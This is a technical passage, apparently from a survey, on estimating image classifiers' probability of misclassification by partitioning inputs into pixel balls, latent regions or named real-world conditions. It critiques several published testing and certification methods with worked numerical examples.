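The cell "wet road at dusk" contains images with and without pedestrians, so no single label is correct for all of them. This isn't a problem as long as people label each image individually.

If some cells have more images than their probabilities warrant, the assessor should weight the cells' failure rates by probability when merging them. Suppose two cells have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09, and the network makes 10 errors on 100 images from the first and one error on 100 images from the second. Pooling the images gives a failure rate of 5.5%, but the correct weighted rate is 1.9%. After splitting a cell, the assessor should estimate the new failure rates from fresh images, because a split chosen to separate the errors in one sample will look more effective in that sample than it is.

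The images also need to be reasonably independent. A hundred frames from one wet evening may all show the same shower and the same pedestrian, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred images from different days.

### Checking that an attribute can be measured

A named attribute is useful only if people agree on which images it fits. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for choosing and testing attributes. Three members of the team looked at 30 MNIST digits, proposed attributes and rated each digit on a five-step scale, with two people rating every image. After discussing their disagreements, they rated another 600 digits. They then looked for a formula that matched the ratings, so that a program could place new digits in cells.

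| Attribute | Ratings within one step of each other | Program's measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 100% | total gap between parts of the digit | 0.90 |
| Boldness | 100% | number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Rotation | not measured | slope of a line fitted to the pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | 66% | average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

The team dropped smoothness and kept the other three. But a correlation of 0.43 means the program's measure of rotation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in people's ratings. Cells based on that measure will contain many digits that people would put elsewhere. An assessor can still use these cells in the sum for pmi, because the program assigns every image to exactly one cell. The assessor should, however, describe them using the formula rather than the word "rotation".

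### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Tables of conditions grow quickly as factors and values are added. Ten factors with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells, so even a million labelled images would average less than one per cell. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage* that ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625 cells.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of values for any two or three factors, instead of every combination of all the factors' values. A list of tests with this coverage is called a covering array. The following four images cover every pair of values for three factors with two values each.

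| Image | Road | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | fully visible |
| 2 | dry | dusk | partly hidden |
| 3 | wet | day | partly hidden |
| 4 | wet | dusk | fully visible |

The saving is much larger with more factors. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in total. Each image covers 45 of them, and a good list needs only about 30 images. For triples of factors, there are 7,680 combinations, and the list needs at least 64 images.

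*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of factor values that appear in a data set. Valid combinations exclude impossible ones, such as snow on the road at 35°C. The assessor first has to divide continuous factors, such as temperature, into a finite number of values.

Pair coverage can miss failures that occur only when three values combine. A detector that fails only on partly hidden pedestrians on wet roads at dusk passes all four tests in the table. Testing a single image for each pair also gives almost no information about how often the network fails on that pair.

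The pairs also do not form a partition. With ten factors, every image belongs to 45 pairs, so their probabilities add up to 45 instead of 1. An assessor can use pair coverage to find conditions missing from the data, and then estimate pmi with a coarser partition based on the two or three factors that matter most.

### Searching for failures on a map

An assessor who has chosen readable axes can also search each cell for failures. The DeepHyperion tool does this on a map whose axes are two of the measured attributes, such as boldness and discontinuity.

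1. Convert 900 MNIST test images of the digit 5 into smooth curves and place them on the map.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and slightly move the points that control the curves of its digit.
3. Draw the new digit, measure its attributes and find its cell. Keep it if the cell is empty, or if the classifier is closer to an error on it than on the digit already there. The tool measures closeness by subtracting the highest confidence in any wrong class from the confidence in the correct one.
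4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for an hour.

The classifier was right on 99.8% of the test images, but for every pair of attributes, the search found failures in more than 100 cells of a map with up to 25 intervals on each axis. A developer can see from the map whether the failures are mostly thin, broken or tilted digits.

Zohdinasab and colleagues also report each cell's failure probability, which is the number of failures divided by the number of images the search generated there. They treat a combination of attributes as high-risk if this probability is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. Eight failures in eight images are enough to meet both thresholds at 95% confidence.

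This figure can't be used as the cell's failure rate, because the search keeps the digits closest to failure and makes new ones from them, which produces far more failures than ordinary handwriting would. The images are also derived from one another, while the confidence interval assumes independent draws. Repeated small changes can also turn a 5 into another digit. An assessor should use the map to choose which cells to investigate, then collect real images from those cells to estimate the rate.

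The team also tested a simulated car that steers by camera. The map with the most failing cells, about 53 per run, had axes for how much the steering varied and the car's average distance from the middle of its lane. Since a failure meant leaving the lane, these axes partly measure the outcome itself. They also don't suit a partition, because nobody can assign a road to a cell until the car has driven it, and retraining the network would move the same road to a different cell.

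### Covering combinations of latent intervals

Attributes that people can name and measure are hard to find for complicated images. Dola and colleagues avoid this problem by applying combinatorial coverage to the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Their method discards images that look unlike the training data, encodes the rest, and ignores latent coordinates that carry no information. It divides each remaining coordinate into intervals and counts how many combinations of two or three intervals the test images cover. Covering every combination across all the coordinates would be infeasible, since some of their data sets had around 10^81 of them.

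*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turns this measure into a test generator called CIT4DNN. It builds a covering array of latent intervals, picks a point for each row and decodes it into an image. With 20 equally probable intervals per coordinate, 528 to 832 images covered all feasible pairs of intervals, depending on the data set. MNIST had nine useful coordinates, which give up to 672,000 triples of intervals, and 14,658 images covered all the feasible ones.

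CIT4DNN can also restrict the tests to rare parts of the latent distribution. The table shows how often two classifiers trained on the same data gave different answers, which the team counted as a fault.

| Part of the latent distribution | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Shell holding 99% of the probability | 5.2% of 14,658 images | 24.4% of 17,777 images |
| Two thin shells holding about 0.01% | 19.6% of 16,073 images | 27.0% of 18,366 images |

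Rare digits caused nearly four times as many disagreements as common ones. But if operational images follow the latent distribution, the thin shells can add at most 0.0001 to pmi, even if the classifier misclassifies every image in them.

The results for common digits also show that these tests do not resemble ordinary use. The two MNIST classifiers were wrong on 0.95% and 1.47% of real test images, so they disagreed on at most 2.42% of them, less than half their disagreement rate on the generated images. The covering array includes unusual combinations more often than they occur in ordinary use, and some decoded images may have no clear label. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that methods that manipulate latent spaces often have trouble keeping their images meaningful.

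Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with a later version of DeepHyperion on DeepHyperion's own maps. CIT4DNN's mixture of common and rare tests filled more cells in under two minutes than DeepHyperion did in an hour. Latent intervals can therefore produce tests that vary widely in named attributes, even though no one specified those attributes. But an engineer can't tell from a failure in "interval 3 of coordinate 7", or in any other unnamed cell, which photographs to collect.

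### Estimating errors and testing the estimate somewhere new

A failure rate measured in one city may be wrong in another, even for the same named cell. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines a statistical estimate of a network's errors with a test of whether the estimate still holds in a new environment. In one of its examples, a network uses images to estimate the position of a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

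1. Divide the car's positions and speeds into cells, which the team calls tiles. There are 1,008.
2. Collect 100 images in each tile and sort the network's errors by size. For each size, calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a cautious confidence interval for a probability. With three errors of a given size in 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.
3. Combine these intervals with the control rules and the equations of motion. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of reaching the goal that is consistent with all the intervals.
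4. In the new environment, record the network's errors again. Start by treating every possible set of error probabilities as equally likely, and update this with the new counts. The result gives the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals, which the team calls conformance.

The method gives a statistical estimate of the errors in each tile and treats everything else in the picture as random. The estimate isn't a claim about any particular set of images or embeddings, so an assessor can use the same idea for cells such as "wet road at dusk".

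Suppose a detector makes 20 errors on 1,000 images of that cell in one city. The 95% interval for its failure rate is 1.2% to 3.1%. If it makes nine errors on 200 images in a second city, the probability that the new rate lies in the old interval is about 9%. If it makes four errors on 200 images, the same 2% rate as in the first city, the probability is still only about 64%. Low conformance can therefore mean that the conditions have changed or that there are too few new images.

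Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent moving towards a target whose position it could only estimate. Conformance was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four environments with unchanged conditions, and zero in ten environments with a shifted error. The separation is clear, but the shifts were large enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The team left out smaller shifts because it could not be certain that they fell outside the original model. The results therefore show only that the method detects drastic changes.

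The overall score is a median over the tiles because tiles with few images have unreliable scores. Nearly half the tiles could have zero conformance without lowering the median. An assessor should list the worst tiles separately, especially those that occur often in use.

The size of the tiles had a large effect on the proven probability of success.

| Tile size | Proven probability of reaching the target | Conformance |
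|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Large tiles force the model checker to allow for many movements the agent never makes. The main experiment also used tiles of size 0.5 but proved probabilities between 0.69 and 0.84, so some other setting must have differed. The trend is therefore more informative than the individual figures. A low guarantee may still result from coarse cells rather than a bad network.

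### Certificates for changes described in words

In two 2026 papers, researchers try to recover formal guarantees for named attributes. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use models with one encoder for images and another for text, both of which produce embeddings of length 1. The model classifies an image by choosing the class description whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's.

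The certificate follows a path through the space of embeddings.

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings define a plane.
2. Split the image's embedding into a part that lies in the plane, with length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it.
3. Rotate the part in the plane towards the second prompt, and leave the remainder unchanged. If e1 and e2 are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the plane, the embedding at angle φ is

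γ(φ) = r · (cos φ · e1 + sin φ · e2) + z⊥

4. For each pair of classes, the difference between their scores along the path is A · cos φ + B · sin φ + C, where A, B and C are known numbers. Solve for the angles at which the difference is zero. The model's answer can change only at these angles, so it is constant in between.

For a photograph of gyoza (Japanese dumplings), with the path scaled from 0 to 1, the answer stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". With the attribute "soft", it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63. With "on a plate", it doesn't change.

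The calculation is exact, but it certifies only embeddings, and a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may have an embedding far from the path. The method therefore includes a misalignment budget δ, the greatest distance allowed between the true embedding and the path. The answer is still guaranteed wherever the winning class leads each other class by more than δ times the distance between their text embeddings. If that distance is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the lead must exceed 0.05.

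Yang, Montague and colleagues tried a range of budgets but did not measure how large δ is for real images. An assessor could do so by photographing the variation and measuring how far the embeddings lie from the path. The team compared its paths with sequences from an image generator that showed each change gradually. The share of the path on which the answer stayed the same differed by an average of 0 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the attribute and the image collection. For real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the average difference was 26.8 points. The evidence from photographs is partly circular because the team used a vision-language model to put them in order.

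*Interpretable but Fragile?* certifies only images that a fixed generator produces. The generator represents each image by yes-or-no concepts, so a program can switch a concept and draw the result. To smooth a classifier in concept space, the method switches each concept at random with a small probability, repeats this many times and takes the classifier's majority answer. With 18 concepts, a certificate that this answer stays the same when up to two concepts change holds with 95% confidence and covers 172 of the 262,144 possible combinations.

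On bird images, the ordinary classifier generally had a larger certified radius in latent space than the concept-based one. In concept space, the concept-based classifier was slightly more accurate at some noise levels, but it was certified against about the same number of concept changes or fewer. When the researchers attacked the unsmoothed classifiers, the concept-based one resisted latent changes better and concept changes worse. Which classifier looks more robust therefore depends on how the assessor defines nearby images.

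The paper uses the label on which the two classifiers agree as its reference, so its certificates are about stability, not correctness. A bird with a different wing colour may belong to another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer.

### Testing an expert's list of attributes

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests networks on edited images rather than providing certificates. An expert writes a requirement and a tree of attributes that should not affect it. For example, a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is in the same lane within ten metres, whatever that vehicle's type or colour.

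The method starts with 100 images on which the network meets the requirement. A diffusion model edits each image ten times, changing only the chosen attribute. A vision-language model then compares the originals with the edited images on which the network fails and describes what changed. The next round tests the most common changes separately. This process revealed that teal vehicles caused failures, although the expert had not listed teal as a colour.

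| Change to the vehicle ahead | Edited images on which the network failed |
|---|---|
| Green | 39.7% |
| Blue | 11.3% |
| Truck | 10.5% |
| Green truck | 25.5% |

These failure rates were measured on edited images and give no guarantee for other images or for embeddings. Automatic checks found that 8.7% of the edited driving images no longer met the requirement's conditions, although the team believes the checks were too strict. Invalid edits could explain some of the failures for blue vehicles and trucks, but they are unlikely to explain the 39.7% failure rate for green vehicles.

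The effects of attributes do not simply add up, since green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general. In a steering test, by contrast, changing the lighting produced a failure rate of 29.1%, changing a traffic-light pole 26.7%, and changing both 51.3%.

### Weak subgroups inside a broad cell

The main objection to named cells is that they are too broad. For example, the network may fail far more often on green vehicles than on others, but a single failure rate for the cell "vehicle ahead" would not show the difference.

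A random sample from real use still estimates the cell's average failure rate correctly, however much the rate varies inside the cell, because it contains green vehicles in the same proportion as the traffic does. This no longer holds if the assessor collects equal numbers of every colour, or if the mix of colours later changes. The table assumes that Mozumder and colleagues' rates for green and blue also hold for real vehicles, and that the network fails on 1% of vehicles of other colours.

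| | Failure rate | Share in town A | Share in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green vehicles | 0.397 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Blue vehicles | 0.113 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Other vehicles | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Failure rate of the whole cell | | 0.028 | 0.098 |

The estimate of 0.028 is right for town A but much too low for town B, perhaps because its taxis are green. Splitting the cell by colour would let an assessor calculate the figure for town B from its traffic.

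Examining individual errors can reveal the weak subgroup, even though the average alone can't. In a random sample of 1,000 images from town A, the network would make about 28 errors. Only about 20 of the images would show a green vehicle, but about eight of the errors would be on those images. If colour made no difference, fewer than one of the 28 errors would involve a green vehicle. People can look for such patterns by sorting the failed images, or use a vision-language model to describe what those images have in common.

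Changes in the error rate over time can also reveal a subgroup. If the mixture of vehicles stayed constant, the number of errors per 1,000 images would usually be between about 18 and 38. A month with 60 errors suggests that the mixture has changed or that something new has appeared on the road.

If the assessor checks 50 attributes, a few will probably look dangerous by chance, so the next step is to collect fresh images of the suspected subgroup and measure its failure rate separately.

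All these checks can miss very rare subgroups. If one image in 1,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. The group can add at most 0.001 to the cell's failure rate, so the estimate of that rate may be nearly right even if the detector misses every wheelchair user. An assessor who needs to rule this out has to name the group in advance and deliberately collect images of it.

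## Combining latent space and pixel distance in one assessment

Many image collections have no record of lighting, weather or viewpoint, so an assessor has no named conditions to count. A latent space can still show which kinds of image are common, and pixel balls are easy to sample. The 2021 reliability model from Liverpool combines the two. It uses an image's latent point to estimate how common the image is, and adds pixel noise to the decoded image to estimate how often the network fails.

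### The 2021 version: a grid in latent space

Zhao and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

1. Train a VAE that reduces each digit to 8 numbers or each photograph to 16.
2. Divide the latent space into a grid, estimate the probability of each cell by kernel density estimation, and rank the cells.
3. Starting with the most probable cells, draw many latent points from each cell and place a pixel ball around each resulting image. Keep the radius small enough for the label to stay the same.
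4. Use the average failure rate of these balls as the failure rate of the latent cell, and weight it by the cell's probability.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 8 | 16 |
| Size of a latent cell | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Cells checked | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Time per cell | 0.43 s | 6.74 s |
| Test error | 0.0235 | 0.0853 |
| Unweighted mean of cell failure rates | 0.107 | 0.238 |
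| Estimated pmi | 0.037 | 0.234 |

At these speeds, the checks take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. The more probable MNIST cells failed less often, so weighting reduced the MNIST estimate by about two thirds, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

The results don't include the checked cells' share of the operational profile, which may be tiny. If the MNIST latent points followed a standard normal distribution, the 170,000 most probable cells of side 0.1 would hold about a millionth of the probability, and cells of side 0.2 only about 0.02%. The true share could be larger if the estimated density has sharp peaks around the recorded digits. But if the assessor had to assume failure in every unchecked cell, a share this small would push the upper limit on pmi close to 1. The 0.037 figure is therefore meaningful only if the unchecked cells behave like the checked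 ones.

### The 2022 version: weighted pixel balls

Dong and colleagues dropped the grid in their fuller version, published in 2022, and sampled pixel balls directly.

1. Encode every image in the collection and fit a density to the latent points. The density at each point becomes the weight w of that image.
2. Decode each latent point and place a pixel ball around the result. The L-infinity radius is 0.300 for MNIST and 0.100 for CIFAR-10, just below the estimated r of 0.369 and 0.106.
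3. Choose k balls at random and estimate the failure rate λ of each.
4. Calculate the weighted average

pmi ≈ (w_1 · λ_1 + … + w_k · λ_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Step 3 used adaptive multilevel splitting, a sampling method for rare events. It draws noisy images, keeps the tenth that come closest to being misclassified, and generates new ones at least that close. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so ten rounds can reach a failure rate of one in ten billion. With 1,000 images per round, this takes about 10,000 images instead of billions. The estimates can differ greatly between balls. In one comparison, an ordinary network had a failure rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ around an MNIST digit, while another had a rate of 0.42 around a CIFAR photograph.

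The table compares the resulting pmi with the test error, for networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training.

| Network | Test error | Balls sampled | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0235 | 70,000 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 70,000 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0854 | 25,000 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 25,000 | 0.097 |

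The ordinary MNIST network has the same training and test errors as the one from 2021, but its estimated pmi is 77 times lower. The CIFAR-10 estimate rose by about a third. The estimates depend heavily on the method, but several parts of it changed at once, so we can't tell from the published figures which change mattered most.

In the CIFAR-10 rows, the adversarially trained network misclassifies almost twice as many test photographs as the ordinary network, but its estimated pmi is less than a third as high. An operator whose images resemble the test photographs would be better off with the ordinary network, and the adversarially trained network is preferable only if the images in use contain noise like that in the pixel balls.

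### Two robots and a medical tool

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to an underwater robot that inspects equipment. In a simulated water tank, the robot had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The network was the object detector YOLOv3. The VAE reduced each 256-by-256-pixel colour image to eight numbers, and the pixel balls had a radius of 0.06.

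The latent density was fairly flat, so weighting had little effect. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, but it also lowered the detector's average precision on test images from 0.917 to 0.854. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects. The team first removed every image that showed objects with different labels, which left each image with a single correct answer. A robot in use will still meet such scenes, so their share of the operational profile belongs in the uncovered probability.

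Adversarial training had a less favourable result on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801 overall, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability when it reduces ordinary accuracy too much.

The third case was CORONET, a decision tree that uses 11 inputs to help doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The team compared its estimate with one from 100,000 plain random samples, and the two agreed. The agreement supports the sampling calculation, but it doesn't show that the random changes resemble differences between real patients.

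The estimated pmi for CORONET also rose with the radius. In a true partition, changing the cell size leaves the total unchanged. Here, a larger radius adds larger disturbances, so the estimate depends on how much noise the assessor chooses to add.

### What the combined figure measures

Dong and colleagues justify the use of latent space by arguing that an image's label depends on its features rather than its individual pixels. But a VAE can only make the operational profile easier to estimate. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, it can't reduce the number of cells to check, because robustness is defined in pixel space. Even with a latent space of eight dimensions, the assessor has the same astronomical number of pixel cells to check, and the balls are a very small sample of them.

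Weighting each ball by latent density causes another problem, because the density at a ball's center doesn't determine how much probability the ball contains. Suppose a latent space has one number, z, distributed uniformly between 0 and 2. Decoded images change by 0.1 in L-infinity distance per unit of z when z is below 1, and by 10 per unit when z is above 1. A pixel ball of radius 0.05 around the image at z = 0.5 contains the decoded images for all z from 0 to 1, which is half of the probability. A ball of the same radius around the image at z = 1.5 contains only those for z from 1.495 to 1.505, or 0.5% of the probability. The latent density is equal at both points, so the method gives the two balls equal weight.

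The balls also leave most of a latent cell unchecked. Moving a pen stroke by one pixel can change a pixel value by 1, more than three times the MNIST radius. If a latent cell includes digits in slightly different positions, a ball around one of them usually won't contain the others. The 2021 version reduces this problem by drawing many points from each cell, but the 2022 version checks only one ball per recorded image.

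Real photographs may fall outside the balls, because each ball is centred on a decoded image. The underwater VAE had a reconstruction loss of 0.0030 on test images. If this is the mean squared error per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is 0.055, close to the radius of 0.06. A photograph lies in the ball only if all 196,608 of its values are within 0.06 of the reconstruction, so almost no photographs would.

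The combined figure therefore estimates how often the network fails on decoded images with added noise. To find the cause of the failures, an assessor can run the network on each original photograph, its decoded version, and the decoded version with noise. If the network fails on 8% of the photographs, 25% of the decoded images and 31% of the noisy ones, most of the extra failures come from the decoder.

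The radius also needs justification. Dong and colleagues set it just below the estimated distance at which labels might change, which does not measure how much noise a camera produces. For CIFAR-10, uniform noise of up to 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 15 brightness steps, much more than the weak sensor noise that pixel balls suit best.

### Counting the operational profile twice

The 2022 formula has a further problem if the recorded images already contain each kind of image in the same proportion as in use. A random choice of balls then already represents common kinds in the right proportions, and multiplying by density counts their frequency a second time.

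Suppose the latent space has two regions of equal size. Region A holds 80% of the profile and has a failure rate of 0.01. Region B holds 20% and has a failure rate of 0.2. The correct pmi is

0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.048

If the assessor draws balls at random from operational data, about 80% of them fall in A and 20% in B. Their plain average is therefore already 0.048. Because the regions are equal in size, their densities are also in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2. Using density as a weight gives

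(0.8 · 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.2 · 0.2) / (0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2) = 0.0144 / 0.68 ≈ 0.021

Region B now has about 6% of the total weight instead of 20%, and the estimate is less than half the correct value. In general, for regions of equal size with probabilities p_i, the formula tends towards

(p_1² · λ_1 + p_2² · λ_2 + …) / (p_1² + p_2² + …)

Double counting can also make the estimate too high. If the two failure rates are swapped, it gives a pmi of 0.189 instead of the correct 0.162. The estimate is too low when rare images fail more often than common ones, which is the more dangerous case.

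This argument follows from the formula and Dong and colleagues' stated assumption that the data are sampled from the operational profile. They say the collection of balls may be biased but don't mention this particular bias. The formula would be right if the balls were spread evenly over the latent space. The 2021 grid also avoids the problem, because it counts each latent cell once before weighting it by its probability.

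Double counting makes no difference if the density is flat or is unrelated to the failure rate. If the collection doesn't represent use, the correct weight is the density in use divided by the density in the collection. If the two densities are equal, every weight is 1 and the plain average is correct.

This may explain part of the very low MNIST figure. Dong and colleagues report that the ordinary network's unweighted mean failure rate was higher than its test error of 0.0235, so weighting reduced the estimate about 50-fold or more, to 0.00047. They attribute the difference to an uneven operational profile. If the digits are a random sample from that profile, the unweighted figure represents it and the weighted one does not. The sampled collection also appears to include the 60,000 digits used to train the network, which would make both figures optimistic.

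Uneven weights also make the result less precise. If 10 of 1,000 balls have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective number of balls is only about 39 (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights). The published variance formula divides by k − 1, or 999, as if all the balls counted equally. If the weights are unrelated to the failure rates, the resulting standard error is about five times too small.

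An assessor can keep the two levels and avoid both problems by dividing the latent space into a few broad groups. The assessor estimates each group's probability from its share of operational images, and its failure rate from a fixed number of images chosen at random from the group. In the example, 100 balls from A and 100 from B would give average failure rates of about 0.01 and 0.2. Weighting these once by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an overall rate of about 0.048.

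### Hierarchical distribution-aware testing

The same two levels can help developers find failures and train the network to avoid them. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, call the distribution of latent points global and the distribution inside each pixel ball local. They write the probability density of an image x as

p(x) = ∫ p_local(x | z) · p_global(z) dz

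The method first selects a latent point z, then an image from the pixel region that belongs to z. It uses only the VAE's encoder and searches around the original image, so blurred reconstructions don't affect the search.

1. For each image, estimate the latent density and predict how easily small changes will fool the network. One indicator of this is how close the network's output for the image is to its output for any image with a different label.
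2. Combine the two scores by multiplication and select the highest-ranked images as starting points.
3. Search the pixel ball around each one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters noisy copies of the image. It first looks for copies that the network misclassifies, and once most of them are misclassified, it also favours copies with less visible changes.

The local level is a probability distribution only in a loose sense. Huang and colleagues represent it with measures of image quality, such as the mean squared difference from the original image, and say that these are not the true local distribution. A change with a small mean squared difference is hard to see, but the difference doesn't measure how often a camera would produce that change.

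They compared the method with testing that draws new images from the latent space without a pixel limit. The pixel limit in the table is the L-infinity radius they derived from r-separation.

| Images | Method | Limit | Average change | Relative density of starting images | Accepted by an automatic validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | latent only | 0.1 | 0.558 | 0.0032 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | two levels | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.0292 | 99.3% |
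| SVHN | latent only | 0.03 | 0.252 | 0.0034 | 100% |
| SVHN | two levels | 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.0132 | 100% |

The latent-only changes averaged 5.6 times the limit for MNIST and 8.4 times for SVHN. Huang and colleagues warn that the original label may no longer be correct for such images, and show a 7 that now looks like a 1. The two-level method stays within the limit because its search can't leave the ball. However, a digit shifted by one pixel can exceed the limit and still keep its label. The distances are therefore a reason to have people relabel the latent-only images, but they don't measure how many labels have changed.

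Much of the method's success in finding failures comes from its choice of starting images. On MNIST, its genetic search found failures around 68% of the images it selected and 21% of randomly chosen ones. A standard attack that uses the network's gradients found failures around 79% of the selected images and 42% of the random ones. The genetic search found fewer failures, but its changes to the images were harder to see. None of these percentages estimates pmi, because the selection favours weak spots and the search looks for the worst case.

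Huang and colleagues then retrained networks on 5,000 of the failures each method had found. The table gives the results for SVHN, where the original networks averaged 94.9% test accuracy.

| Source of the failures | Test accuracy after retraining | Correct on new adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| Gradient attack | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Latent only | 82.3% | 20.6% |

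The two-level method did best on both measures, but the new adversarial examples gave it an advantage because the team also chose them by local image quality. With 50,000 failures, it also reduced test accuracy to 80.6%. If the test images resemble those in use, the failure rate on ordinary images rose from about 0.05 to 0.19, a large increase to accept for removing failures that random noise would seldom cause.

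The definition of overall robustness in this work can also count the profile twice, because it allows the assessor to sample images from the global distribution and then weights each image's result by the image's density.

The same experiments raise doubts about how well the latent space captures what determines the label. Huang and colleagues grouped the latent points without using labels and scored how well the groups matched the true classes, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The scores were 0.565 for MNIST, 0.105 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.015 for SVHN. For the house numbers in SVHN, closeness in this latent space therefore gives almost no information about which digit an image shows. An assessor can still use the space to estimate how common an image is, but shouldn't copy a label from one latent point to its neighbours.

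### Later uses of the two levels

More recent work tends to develop one of the two levels on its own. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the operational profile to language models, while Zhao's 2025 guide concentrates on the local level.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) combines an assessor's prior belief about a classifier with data from operation. It notes that evidence for one part of that belief can come from the same classifier in the same part of its operating conditions, before the assessor collects the operational data. In the two-level method, the assessor would similarly check pixel balls around one set of images and estimate the profile from another. Using separate sets would make the two estimates more independent, but the assessor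 would still have to correct the weights if both sets came from the same profile.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) checks whether the software that optimises a network for particular hardware has changed the network's behaviour. It states the input distribution for every result, such as uniform noise in an L2 or L-infinity ball, or changes to a fixed patch of the image. Changing the distribution requires only a new sampling program, and the verifier and its statistical guarantee stay the same. An assessor could use this approach at the local level to replace uniform noise with noise measured from the camera, and report the failure rate for each.

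## Choosing a partition and defending it

The safer approach is to start with the failures that occur in use, decide what the assessment must guarantee about them, and then draw the cells. An assessor who starts with whatever verifier or generative model is available can end up proving a property that no operator needs.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the variation that causes failures in use. For each image that the network got wrong in trials, find a correctly classified image of the same object and write down what differs, such as low sun, a steeper viewing angle or a dirty lens. If the network hasn't failed yet, use the images on which the correct label won by the smallest margin.
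2. Ask whether a formula, a renderer or an adequate generator exists for that variation. A generator is adequate if it can reproduce new photographs taken at known settings and the network gives the same answers on the reproductions.
3. Fix the claim. A proof covers every input in a stated set. A bound at a stated confidence limits how often the network fails on inputs drawn in a stated way. A search for faults gives developers failures to repair, but it doesn't support a failure rate.
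4. Estimate the uncovered probability before running the checks. Take recent images from use and count how many fall outside all the cells that the team expects to check. If 4% of the images fall outside, the cells alone can't support a pmi target of 0.1%.
5. Choose the cells that support the claim and leave little enough uncovered. If no cells do both, weaken the claim or restrict the conditions of use.

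Pixel balls suit variation that is small at every pixel, and attackers who can alter the image file. Ranges of physical quantities can support a proof when someone can compute the resulting images. If people can recognise the variation but not compute it, the assessor has to use named conditions and sampling. Latent cells are most useful when nobody recorded the conditions, or when the aim is to search for faults. One assessment may need two kinds of cell, for example named conditions for the overall failure rate and pixel balls for tampering.

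*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the procedure of Confiance.ai, a French research programme for safety-critical systems. Whether engineers use formal verification depends on whether formal proofs are acceptable for the application, whether the tools support the network, and how many dimensions the data have. Where formal verification is unsuitable, they disturb the test images and measure how much the network's performance changes. The requirement must state in advance the largest acceptable change for a given strength of disturbance.

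The table compares the three kinds of cell on the five demands.

| Demand | Pixel balls | Latent regions | Real-world conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Likely at a small radius, but people have to search for exceptions | Uncertain, so people have to label a random sample of decoded images | Often follows from the settings in physical cells; people label each image in named ones |
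| A probability that someone can estimate | Impractical for a grid, but randomly chosen balls can serve as a sample | Share of operational images that the encoder places in the cell | Share of operational images with those readings or labels |
| A way to check the network | Proof for many networks, or sampling | Proof along segments or in very few dimensions, otherwise sampling | Proof where a formula, renderer or generator exists, otherwise sampling |
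| Real variation in the right proportions | Weak noise only | Whatever the decoder learned, usually without fine noise | Yes, if the images come from use |
| Coverage of the operational profile | Almost none | Complete for a grid, but often tiny for the verified cells | Complete if every factor has an "other" value, although unlisted factors can vary inside a cell |

### An invented sign-recognition case

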